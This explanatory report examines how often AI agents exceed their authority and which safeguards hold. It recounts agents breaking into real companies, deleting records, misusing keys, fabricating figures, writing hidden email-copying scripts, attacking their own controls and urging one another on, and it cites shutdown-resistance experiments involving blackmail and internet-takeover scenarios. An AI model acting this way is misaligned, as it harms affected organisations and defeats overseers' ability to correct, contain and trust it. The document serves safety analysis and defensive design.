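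OpenAI ran the workplace tests in realistic versions of email, messaging, sales and project-management software. It deliberately included ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. Unauthorised transactions were a common failure, at 38.0% for Sol and 6.8% for Astra. When the models were given rules on when to ask the user, which customers get by default, the rates were 7.4% and 4.3%. Because the rules helped Sol far more, customers who have them gain less from switching to the newer Astra than the rates without the rules suggest. OpenAI chose difficult tasks, so these rates don't predict how often a business's own tasks will go wrong.

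OpenAI also simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 coding tasks from its employees' use of Codex. Of these tests, this one is closest to ordinary work. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and OpenAI describes the overall prevalence as very low. In some of the flagged cases, Astra used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated programs broader permissions than they needed. OpenAI warns that customers' tasks differ from those of its staff.

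The flags depended on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information there. Part of the 53% fall may therefore have come from misbehaviour becoming harder to see. This is less of a problem for the workplace tests, which score what happened to the emails, files and payments.

### Incidents that developers disclosed

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models reached real systems during hacking tests, because someone had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. Hindustan Times summarises them:

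- An early version of Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abort, then entered an outside system and saw one user's personal details.
- Opus 4.7 entered a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, where it copied customers' data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before it backed off.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems installed.

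During tests, Google's agents also entered three companies' systems, and OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's. In the Opus 4.7 case, the agent was told to attack a company and attacked the wrong one. Only the real business it attacked could have approved that, so the attack was unauthorised even though it closely resembled the assigned task. Calculating a rate for the Anthropic incidents would require the number of test runs mistakenly connected to the internet, including those in which the model never left the test.

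In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports on unexpected behaviour by its models, one of which closely resembles the PocketOS case. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes a model that was answering a routine question about earnings in a Californian county when it found an exposed key and used it without authorisation. It still failed to get the figures, then made some up and presented them as data from the source. Another model, asked to list lakes above a certain size, found the right answer, then uploaded its file to the internet without the user's knowledge so that it could cite a web page.

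OpenAI said these reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of how often its models misbehave, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. They are also not a complete list. The company had earlier not disclosed that agents took over a dormant German wiki, because it did not consider the takeover a security incident, and it acknowledged some other cases only after outsiders reported them. The number of published incidents therefore depends partly on a developer's threshold for disclosure.

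A case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November shows how much the definition of a violation matters. *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* (Schock, 2026) describes an internal research model that was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities during training. Partway through, its software condensed the conversation to save space. The model then searched for a script about vehicle costs that the user had never mentioned. When it found nothing, it wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an address nobody had requested, and in its reasoning called the recipient an "attacker". It continued after it saw the real task again.

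The model never ran the scripts, and no email went out. OpenAI thinks the behaviour might come from training to resist prompt injection, but is uncertain. This run would be recorded as a serious failure if a researcher counted preparations, but as clean if they counted only completed actions.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico attributes the decision to the kind of behaviour that AISI saw in GPT-6 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision is better evidence of OpenAI's concern than of how often the model exceeded its scope, because "not reliably" could mean one run in ten or one in ten thousand.

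### Collections of reported incidents

The largest collection of cases without an attacker comes from Cyera, a data-security company. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public reports of AI incidents between September 2023 and May 2026, taken from incident databases, the security press and online forums. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort the reports and reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

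Halamish and Tokarev use the number 188 inconsistently. Elsewhere in the article, they use it for cases that directly involved companies' production environments, but an agent can harm a company without touching production. Their three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents. These add up to 218, which matches neither total.

Many of the cases also have little to do with authority. The collection includes robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers, agents that ran up $47,000 bills in endless loops, and a trading agent that lost 62% of its capital, which can happen even when the owner approved the trades. The 65 cases of deleted data or code are more relevant, but their details are not always reliable. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway later reported a full recovery. Other examples rest on one user's complaint. In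 one, a user said that Claude Code had moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, between his trading accounts when he had asked it only to close one position.

*The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a series of articles about damage caused by agents, which Cyera published alongside the launch of its product Agent Guardian. Cyera therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a broad definition, though this doesn't make the cases false.

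Of the 7,246 reports collected, 188 (2.6%) met Cyera's criteria. This is not the share of agent runs that went wrong, because nobody knows how many runs companies carried out over those years. Halamish and Tokarev also expect that companies leave many incidents unreported, especially leaked secrets and bypassed controls that caused no visible damage.

Reported cases rose sharply in December 2025, after only 27 in the previous eleven months, and Halamish and Tokarev link this to the spread of coding agents. The number of incidents can rise even when the failure rate falls. If companies run agents ten times as often and each run is half as likely to fail, incidents still rise fivefold.

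The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, according to Hindustan Times. That is about 340 in a month, compared with Cyera's 188 in almost three years. Increased use of agents can't plausibly explain such a large gap, so the two organisations must be counting quite different things.

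### Surveys of firms

Surveys can include incidents that companies never made public. Claw Times reports that 65% of organisations in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had experienced at least one cybersecurity incident caused by AI agents in the previous 12 months. The consequences included data exposure (61%), unintended actions in business processes (41%) and financial losses (35%). The Alliance ran the survey with Token Security, which sells software for managing agents' identities and access.

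That definition covers more than unauthorised action, since it could include an agent that an outsider deceived or one that made a mistake while carrying out an approved instruction. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports similarly high figures. TechRadar files the story under Dataiku, a seller of AI software. "Gone rogue" is even vaguer, and managers might apply it to anything from a deleted database to a badly worded email.

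Even a perfect survey of this kind would not yield a rate per run. If each run has the same small probability p of an incident, a firm that carries out n runs in a year has at least one incident with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose every firm carries out 1,000 runs a year. For 65% of them to have at least one incident, the chance of an incident per run must be about 1 in 1,000. If every firm instead carries out a million runs, the chance is only about 1 in a million. The survey result fits both cases, although agents in the second case are a thousand times more reliable. Real firms also differ in how much they use agents and how many incidents they notice.

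### What a clean test record leaves open

A company might decide to trust its own tests instead. Suppose it tests an agent in 10,000 runs and finds no violation. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)^10,000. To find the highest rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence, the company sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 10,000.

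Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is always about 3 divided by the number of clean runs. If the company then uses the agent for 50,000 similar runs a day, the limit becomes

50,000 × 3 / 10,000 = 15 violations a day.

The true number might be zero, but the tests can't establish that. Most violations would probably be minor, but if one in a hundred destroyed something important, 15 violations a day would mean a serious loss about once a week.

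Lowering the limit to one violation a day would take 150,000 clean runs, and lowering it to one a year would take almost 55 million. The five models that took no unsanctioned action in AISI's July test averaged only about nine runs each. Nine clean runs rule out only violation rates above about 28%, so AISI's data can't show that any one of these models is safer than Mythos 5, which had violations in 21% of its runs.

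The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the work. An agent may never come across a stray token in 10,000 test runs, then find one on its first day in a real company. OpenAI gives a similar warning about Astra's 0% in the planted-target test, which covered two services during unusually hard hacking problems. Failures can also cluster. If a software update changes an error message, thousands of copies of the same agent may misread it on the same afternoon, after months without a violation.

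### Whether greater capability raises the rate

AISI's simulation and OpenAI's system card seem to conflict. Each newer OpenAI model completed more out-of-scope attacks than the one before in AISI's simulation, but Astra kept to its limits far more often than Sol in OpenAI's tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for highlighting the favourable comparison in its launch announcement and leaving out independent findings that undercut it, although the system card describes them. Socket sells software-security tools, but its criticism of the announcement is fair.

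The conflict arises partly because AISI's percentages measure completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. If two models each attempt an attack in 40% of runs, but the weaker one succeeds in one attempt out of eight and the stronger one in three out of four, they complete attacks in 5% and 30% of runs respectively. These numbers are invented, but they show that a gap like AISI's can arise even when both models overstep equally often. However, AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often in general, so skill probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

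GPT-6 Astra is much more skilled than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking into networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test on a well-defended simulated network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had again disabled the safeguards, and no human defenders took part. The agents had instructions to break in, so the test doesn't measure how often they would try without permission.

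Comparing one generation with the next also mixes the effects of capability and training, because OpenAI changed how it teaches its models to respect limits. The GPT-5.6 family allows a rough comparison within a generation. Its three models, from lowest to highest score on a demanding medical test, are Luna, Terra and Sol. In the workplace tests without rules on when to ask, they caused harmful or unapproved outcomes in 19.7%, 13.5% and 18.8% of runs, respectively, so the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability.

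Greater capability could make agents exceed their authority less often or more often. A more capable agent should understand more easily that an "access denied" message is deliberate, and it can complete more tasks without breaking a rule. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But people tend to give better agents harder work, and a more capable agent has more ways to get around a barrier if it decides to. For ordinary office tasks, the evidence better supports the view that training can lower the rate even as capability grows. For difficult hacking tasks without safeguards, AISI's results give more reason to expect the rate to rise with capability.

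Losses can also rise when the violation rate falls. In OpenAI's workplace tests, the overall rate fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra, a factor of about 5.5. If a company responded by giving the newer agent access to more important systems, and the average violation then did ten times as much damage, its expected losses per run would almost double.

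## Which safeguards still work when the agent misjudges?

Training has made newer agents exceed their limits less often in most of OpenAI's tests, but a company that connects an agent to a production system still needs safeguards for runs that go wrong. The company can test those safeguards by assuming the agent has already decided to delete the customer database and working out whether the database would survive.

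### Written instructions

An instruction such as "never delete production data" works only through the agent's judgement. An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy will think the instruction doesn't apply. Another agent may recognise the limit and carry on anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning of an agent that called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, but weighed this against its goal of finding a solution. The agents carried out a larger intrusion over the following days.

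During a long task, the software can also drop instructions when it condenses the conversation, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests repeating the critical ones. In its interim advice of August 2026, the NCSC also tells organisations not to "rely on prompting alone", according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

Good instructions make a bad decision less likely, but they offer no further protection if an agent reads them and still decides to delete the database. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, but it didn't say how much of the drop came from the instructions.

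### Identities and credentials

An agent that logs in as an employee can do everything the employee can, and the logs show the employee's name. The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026, published by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. A company should keep a register of its agents, and its systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't listed. A separate identity lets the company cut off one agent without locking out a person, but it doesn't protect a database that the agent's own account is allowed to delete.

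Narrow permissions protect a production system even when the agent misjudges, but they have to cover every credential the agent can reach, including stray tokens like the one at PocketOS. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC counts keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's blast radius.

Turner describes a method that keeps credentials away from the agent. The agent sends its request to a proxy, an intermediate program that adds the credential before passing the request on. The agent can't copy or reuse a credential it never receives, though it can still misuse any request the proxy accepts.

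A credential can also expire quickly. Suppose a shop gives its agent a token that works for ten minutes so that it can delete an old test database. If the token ends up in a file, another agent that finds it the next day can't use it. But the first agent can still make a mistake within those ten minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends making a fresh permission decision for each request, rather than checking only when an agent starts, because the system may otherwise rely on an approval that no longer holds.

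### Checking a deletion request

A policy check is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks any request that breaks fixed rules. Uchibeke has published a detailed design called the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits.

Suppose the shop's agent is allowed to delete 12 test volumes, which its passport lists by identifier. The agent mistakes volume 82, which holds live orders, for a leftover test copy. When it calls the deletion tool on that volume, the program takes these steps.

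| Step | What the program checks | Result for volume 82 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the passport is active | It is, so the check continues. |
| 2 | Whether the passport includes deleting volumes | It does. |
| 3 | Whether a policy exists for deletions | One exists. Without it, the program would refuse. |
| 4 | Whether the passport meets the policy's required level of identity verification | It does. |
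| 5 | Whether the request breaks a rule | Volume 82 isn't on the list, so the program refuses. |
| 6 | Whether the action needs approval | The program never gets this far. |

The program signs a record of the refusal, and the request never reaches the hosting company. The agent's reasons make no difference because none of the steps uses them.

The rule works because it relies on a list the agent can't edit. If the rule had allowed the deletion of any volume labelled "test", and the agent had supplied the label, it would have mistakenly labelled the orders volume "test" and deleted it. The drawback is that the agent can't delete a thirteenth test volume until somebody adds it to the list.

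Uchibeke tested the design in a public game in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). Under the strictest policy, none of 879 succeeded, even though players sometimes convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate. This makes the game a fair test of whether a policy check holds after the model has misjudged.

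The 0% is less impressive than it looks, however. In one place, Uchibeke says the strictest policy allowed no capabilities and set a limit of $0, which would also block legitimate transfers. Elsewhere, he says it allowed transfers to approved recipients within set limits. Players also chose their own level, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software. He cites separate academic work on a similar system, PCAS, which raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%.

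A policy check that judges each request separately can miss harm that builds up over several requests. An agent with a £50 refund limit can still make a hundred refunds of £49. In Tallam's example, an agent reads confidential material and later sends a message outside the company. Each action would be acceptable alone, so his design keeps track of the whole session. It can also respond in ways other than allowing or refusing a request, such as narrowing the agent's permissions, deferring the action or passing the decision to a person. Uchibeke's design also includes passing the decision to a person, at step 6, but his reference software doesn't yet implement it.

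### Policy checks in a cloud network

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a system that has been in production for eight months. More than 20 of the system's agents help run a cloud provider's network across hundreds of data centres, where one misconfigured device could cause a regional outage.

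The system first verifies the identities of the agent and the person it is working for. The agent never gets more permissions than that person has. The request then has to pass five layers:

1. The account belongs to the right security group.
2. The agent may use this tool.
3. The agent may use this function of the tool, such as reading a device's settings but not changing them.
4. The values in the request are acceptable, so a rule might refuse any environment whose name begins with "prod".
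5. The circumstances are right. For example, the system might allow the request only during an active incident and for no more than ten devices.

The agents can read data from the core network systems but can't change those systems directly. When an agent judges that a device needs repair, it hands the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have reviewed and tested. Some production changes need approval from several people, and agents can't start that approval process.

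Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes in the eight months. The system detected 47 attempts to gain wider permissions and blocked them all. Each check took 3.2 milliseconds on average. They also found that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because they hallucinated capabilities. Such errors seem common enough that a company should expect them.

These figures are self-reported, without a comparison system. The zero also follows partly from the design, because the agents had no permission to write to the core systems. If a badly written policy had permitted a change that nobody with the authority to approve it wanted, the system might well have recorded the change as authorised. An agent can also choose the wrong playbook or device, and a well-tested restart procedure will then restart a device that was working. Capping the number of devices limits the damage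 from that mistake but doesn't prevent it.

### Routes around a check

A policy check protects the database only if it covers every way the agent could delete the database. Chen and colleagues studied this with AuthorityLens, which counts how many participants an agent system needs for each outcome. They inspected the source code of three coding agents and ran experiments with synthetic data and credentials. The 599 outcomes they studied cover areas such as files, networks, identity and data systems. They compared 13 configurations: three of Codex, two of OpenCode and eight of Google's Gemini CLI.

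In Gemini CLI, the agent could reach the same 552 outcomes in each of three modes, but the number that needed the user's confirmation varied. It was 473 in the default mode, 382 in a mode that approves file edits automatically, and seven in a mode called "Yolo". When the researchers switched on a second model as a reviewer, the agent needed the reviewer's agreement for all but 11 of the 552 outcomes.

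Codex and OpenCode show why it matters whether a safeguard only inspects commands or also restricts what they can reach. Both tools inspect certain commands before running them, but Chen and colleagues found that an agent could sometimes get the same effect in a way the inspection missed. Codex also has a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. The sandbox still blocked the deletion of files outside the agent's workspace, so the agent needed a second participant. OpenCode had no such sandbox, so an agent that got past the inspection could delete the file alone. The researchers reported these weaknesses privately to both developers in September 2026.

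The shop's agent could likewise bypass its deletion tool and send a command straight to the hosting company. The list of 12 volumes would then protect the orders only if the program also checked that command or the sandbox blocked the connection. According to Turner, the NCSC says agents should always run in sandboxes and recommends blocking network connections by default where possible. It also warns that agents may find flaws in a sandbox, so it wants several layers of isolation.

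Adding more agents doesn't necessarily add protection either. OpenCode can start a helper agent meant for exploring code, and Chen and colleagues found that this helper could achieve all 537 of the main agent's outcomes by itself. Their method can miss a route to an outcome, which would make a system look safer than it is.

### Human approval at an agent's speed

If a person has to approve the deletion of volume 82, the orders survive if that person notices the mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval for actions where errors would be serious, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. It says system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that has mistaken the volume for a test copy would have no reason to request approval.

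People who see a long series of harmless requests may stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove fatigue, because if one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all requests. The share of harmful requests that users approved would be a better measure.

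Agents can act faster than people can review their actions. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 agent actions from the busiest day of the attack. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 64 hours to review them. The NCSC warns that this difference in speed makes problems harder to spot, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Greenberg reports the NCSC's view that an agent "is not ready for deployment" if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

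Approval is more realistic for a few important actions. If the shop's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and five of them delete something, an employee has time to examine those five. The approval screen should include facts that don't come from the agent, such as how many customer orders the shop saved to volume 82 that morning. If it shows only the agent's description, "unused test volume", the employee will probably approve the mistaken deletion.

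Human review worked in AISI's July incident, when a project's maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code. The accountancy body ICAEW notes that AISI's report treats human review as critical to limiting the damage. But a maintainer who examines a proposed change has more time and context than someone who approves prompts all day.

The NCSC distinguishes between agents whose actions a person approves beforehand, agents watched by a person who can intervene, and agents that run without review. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests organisations might first run agents during office hours, then on nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

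### Approval by two parties

Requiring two approvals protects a database from one careless reviewer only if the other doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of bad deletions. Both will miss the same deletion 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if the second reviewer always copies the first.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that several agents approve an action with moderate stakes, and that a human approve it as well if the stakes are high. A second model can work fast enough to review the first. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

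But another agent's agreement can make things worse. During the attack, one agent paused, reasoning that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline, according to OpenAI. For volume 82, someone who knows the shop's databases and hasn't relied on the agent's account would be a better second approver than another agent.

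### Delays, backups and logs

Delayed deletion can still protect data after every earlier safeguard has failed. The agent's request succeeds, but the data remains for a while, now 48 hours on Railway. Somebody has to notice the mistake before that time runs out. If staff open an archive once a month and the agent deletes it on Friday evening, the 48 hours end on Sunday, probably before anyone notices. The delay also doesn't help if the agent overwrites records or sends them to a stranger, and it may protect nothing if the agent's account can cancel it.

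A backup that none of the agent's credentials can reach will survive the agent's mistakes, but the company loses any changes made since the last copy. The company should also practise restoring the data, since a backup can fail without anyone noticing. Backups help less with mistakes that are hard to spot, such as wrongly deleting a penicillin allergy from a patient's record. By the time a doctor discovers the error, every recent copy may contain it.

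Logs help the company work out what to restore and who was responsible, though they can't prevent the loss of the database. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a human review any request to delete them before it is carried out. These measures would have stopped the patching agent in the directorate's example from destroying the firewall logs. The agencies concede that agents' logs can be so large and repetitive that important entries are hard to find.

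The NCSC also wants agents' activity on other organisations' systems to be easy to trace. Turner mentions identifying details in the agent's messages and network addresses that outsiders can look up. With this information, Hugging Face might have learned sooner whom to contact. The information would be weaker evidence if an agent could remove or change it.

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. Reversibility is often affordable for a database, because storing data for two extra days costs little. Extra storage doesn't help with an instant payment or a drug that a nurse has already given.

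### Emergency shutdown

The NCSC's interim advice is that operators should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent. Stopping its program may not be enough, so operators should also be able to cut its network access and its connection to the model. These controls protect against a long series of harmful actions, but seldom against a single quick one.

AISI contained its July incident within about an hour of discovering it. OpenAI now intends to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and to pause the work automatically if the problem isn't resolved. Both responses are fast for people, but the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. An automatic response could be faster, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly, though such rules will sometimes interrupt harmless work.

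Somebody also has to use the switch. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several early warnings. In early July, the company removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the internal software service that the agents had been misusing. By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access through the rebuilt service and started a new message board. OpenAI explains that the people who led the response to the outage didn't know about the first board or its significance. They had repaired the service without realising that they also needed to stop the agents that had damaged it.

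### The cost of narrow permissions

An agent with no access to anything would be the safest, but it would be useless. Gemini CLI's planning mode, which removes the command line, reduces the number of outcomes the agent can reach from 552 to 76. That may suit an agent that only needs to suggest a plan, but someone else then has to carry it out.

Malik and colleagues found a smaller drawback. Their system wrongly blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations, or one or two a day if the rate applies to all of the agents' roughly 450 daily operations. A larger problem is that an agent can work only while the person it acts for has an active session. If a router fails at 3 a.m., the agent may have to wait until someone logs in.

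The most restrictive recommendation is the Five Eyes advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. This would rule out much of the work companies most want agents to do. The agencies present it as a precaution until security practices and standards mature. That is reasonable for payments, medical orders and identity systems, because so little is known about how often agents fail in ordinary use. But limiting agents to low-risk tasks isn't enough if their access is still high-risk, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

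Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with a coding agent that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. A common type of access token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. A narrower token would be enough for the summary, but the next task might be to repair a failing build, which requires permission to change code. A user who has to approve each extension may eventually grant broad access to avoid the interruptions.

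The proposed elastic least privilege scheme lets an agent's permissions grow for a task and then shrink again. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can request more, up to a limit its owner has set. Extra permissions expire automatically. While the agent holds them, they use up a budget that slowly refills, and more powerful permissions use more of it. The agent can see how much each permission uses when it plans its work, and it can give back permissions it no longer needs.

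Some combinations are forbidden at any price. One example is an agent that has read text from outsiders, has seen sensitive data and can send information out. The price multiplier depends on the share φ of the forbidden combination that the agent has already accumulated in the session:

multiplier = 1 / (1 − φ).

With one of the three elements, the multiplier is 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third, so an agent that has read public comments and private code can't get permission to publish anything in the same session, even if it has since given up its access to the code.

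The refusals, expiry dates and spending limit would still work if the agent misjudged, because a separate program enforces them. The prices work only if the agent takes them into account, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that it has no natural reason to save its budget. They cite a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Visible prices might reduce that, but the proposal has no test results yet. Even a perfect version would not stop an agent from making a mistake with permissions it properly holds.

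### Authorisation or alignment

Uchibeke calls the gap between what agents can do and what they should do "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem". Alignment means training a model to act as its developers and users intend. He argues that training only makes bad actions less likely, and that changing a model's behaviour requires more training. A policy check gives the same answer every time, and a company can change its rules in an afternoon. On this view, nobody needs to know why the agent tried to delete volume 82, because the check blocks the deletion regardless.

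OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Its agents attacked the controls, including the software service meant to limit their internet access. OpenAI attributes this partly to tasks the agents had no acceptable way to give up on. The 198 tasks that its models had never solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded some of the agents' cheating while training the model mainly responsible.

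Stricter isolation can fail because its controls may have unknown flaws, and OpenAI's agents found several such flaws. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that security controls must be robust and independent of one another, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all. Someone on Uchibeke's side could reply that stricter isolation would have prevented the incident whatever the agents were trying to do, since the service had an internet connection and staff had seen an agent gain forbidden access in May. That reply depends on a company being able to build controls without flaws.

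The disagreement is narrower than Uchibeke's slogan suggests, since he also writes that production systems need alignment, policy checks, sandboxes and later evaluation together. For an agent at a company like PocketOS, authorisation is the better place to start, because a hosting company can offer narrower tokens without retraining a model. Alignment matters more when an agent is skilled enough to break the controls, or when the harmful action is within its permissions. For example, a hospital that lets an agent update allergy lists can't write a rule that blocks every wrong update, because the program enforcing it would have to determine which patient the note was about.

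## Could such failures become catastrophic?

Some wrong actions will get past every safeguard, as a wrong change to an allergy list can. So far, the affected companies have mostly been able to repair the damage from stray agents. PocketOS got its data back, and Hugging Face rebuilt its machines. A failure becomes a catastrophe when neither the affected organisations nor those that would normally help them can absorb the harm. Experts who have looked at the same incidents disagree about whether agents could do that much harm.

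### The view that this is an ordinary risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners advise organisations to manage AI agents within their existing cyber security frameworks instead of building a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems", which run on the same hardware and networks as other software and face many of the same threats. The remedies are therefore familiar ones, such as careful access management, continuous monitoring and layered defences.

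In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that the agents in the Hugging Face attack did what their training had taught them and that their isolation was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the attack negligence. Küsters, in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, attributes the risk to how much autonomy people give a model, not to the model itself. If he is right, a company can reduce the risk by giving its models less autonomy.

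### The view that agents are a new kind of risk

Established controls mostly depend on engineers being able to anticipate what a program will do and on staff having time to react. An agent chooses its own steps and can finish before anyone reads the first alert. The Five Eyes agencies accept part of this argument, writing that rules designed for people don't always work for agents and that agents may combine tools in unexpected sequences.

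In one invented example, several agents plan work, look things up and carry out tasks for each other. A small flaw in the coordinating software makes the agents keep replanning and passing on vague tasks, until the extra traffic strains the system. Some agents then make up results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which feeds harmful instructions back to the group. No single bug explains the outcome, so an engineer who tested each part separately might have found nothing seriously wrong.

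Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, says that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause real disruption (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, says that AI, unlike people, does not understand the unstated assumptions in an instruction, so an agent told to collect data may break into websites to get it. He worries most about an industrial disaster.

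### The view that humans could lose control

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the incidents of 2026 could foreshadow something much worse. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that the limited damage at Hugging Face should reassure nobody, because a more capable swarm (a large group of cooperating agents) with similarly bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he also rejected the idea that only one company had failed, writing that less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

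Amodei's most specific warning is that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of this kind might be able to seize the whole internet with "a persistent botnet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*). A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that carry out someone else's commands. Counted from the essay, the period runs from March to September 2027. Amodei was describing what a swarm might become able to do, not forecasting that one will do it.

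Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, gave a related warning at a conference in Delhi in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times, he said that significant loss-of-control events were already happening in cyberspace and "could easily occur in financial markets". The newspaper describes this as a warning about agents trading on stolen financial information, but does not report how likely he thinks that is.

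Russell described a more extreme scenario in which AI systems shut down American air traffic control for several weeks, then take over the internet to prevent the government from switching them off. According to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, he said that shutting down the internet to stop them would cost tens of trillions of dollars, and that thousands or even millions of people might die as supply chains collapsed. He bases his belief that AI systems would resist on experiments in which an engineer was supposedly going to turn the models off. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports him saying that models searched the engineer's email and blackmailed him. Such experiments are evidence that a model may resist shutdown in a staged situation, but they provide little evidence about whether it could take over the internet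 and keep control of it.

### What the scientific panels found

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, published a brief on the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, titled *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts by itself. It calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the default interpretation of the attack and the immediate lesson. But it considers another possibility more serious, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

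According to its summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will remain controllable. Its earlier report, from July 2026, found that reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous systems were lacking, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

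In February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. A separate group of experts published this report, but its chair, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel, so any agreement between the two is not fully independent.

### Failures that happen together

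Suppose 1,000 firms each let an agent run an important system, and each firm has a 0.1% chance of a severe failure every year. The expected number of failures is

1,000 × 0.001 = 1 a year.

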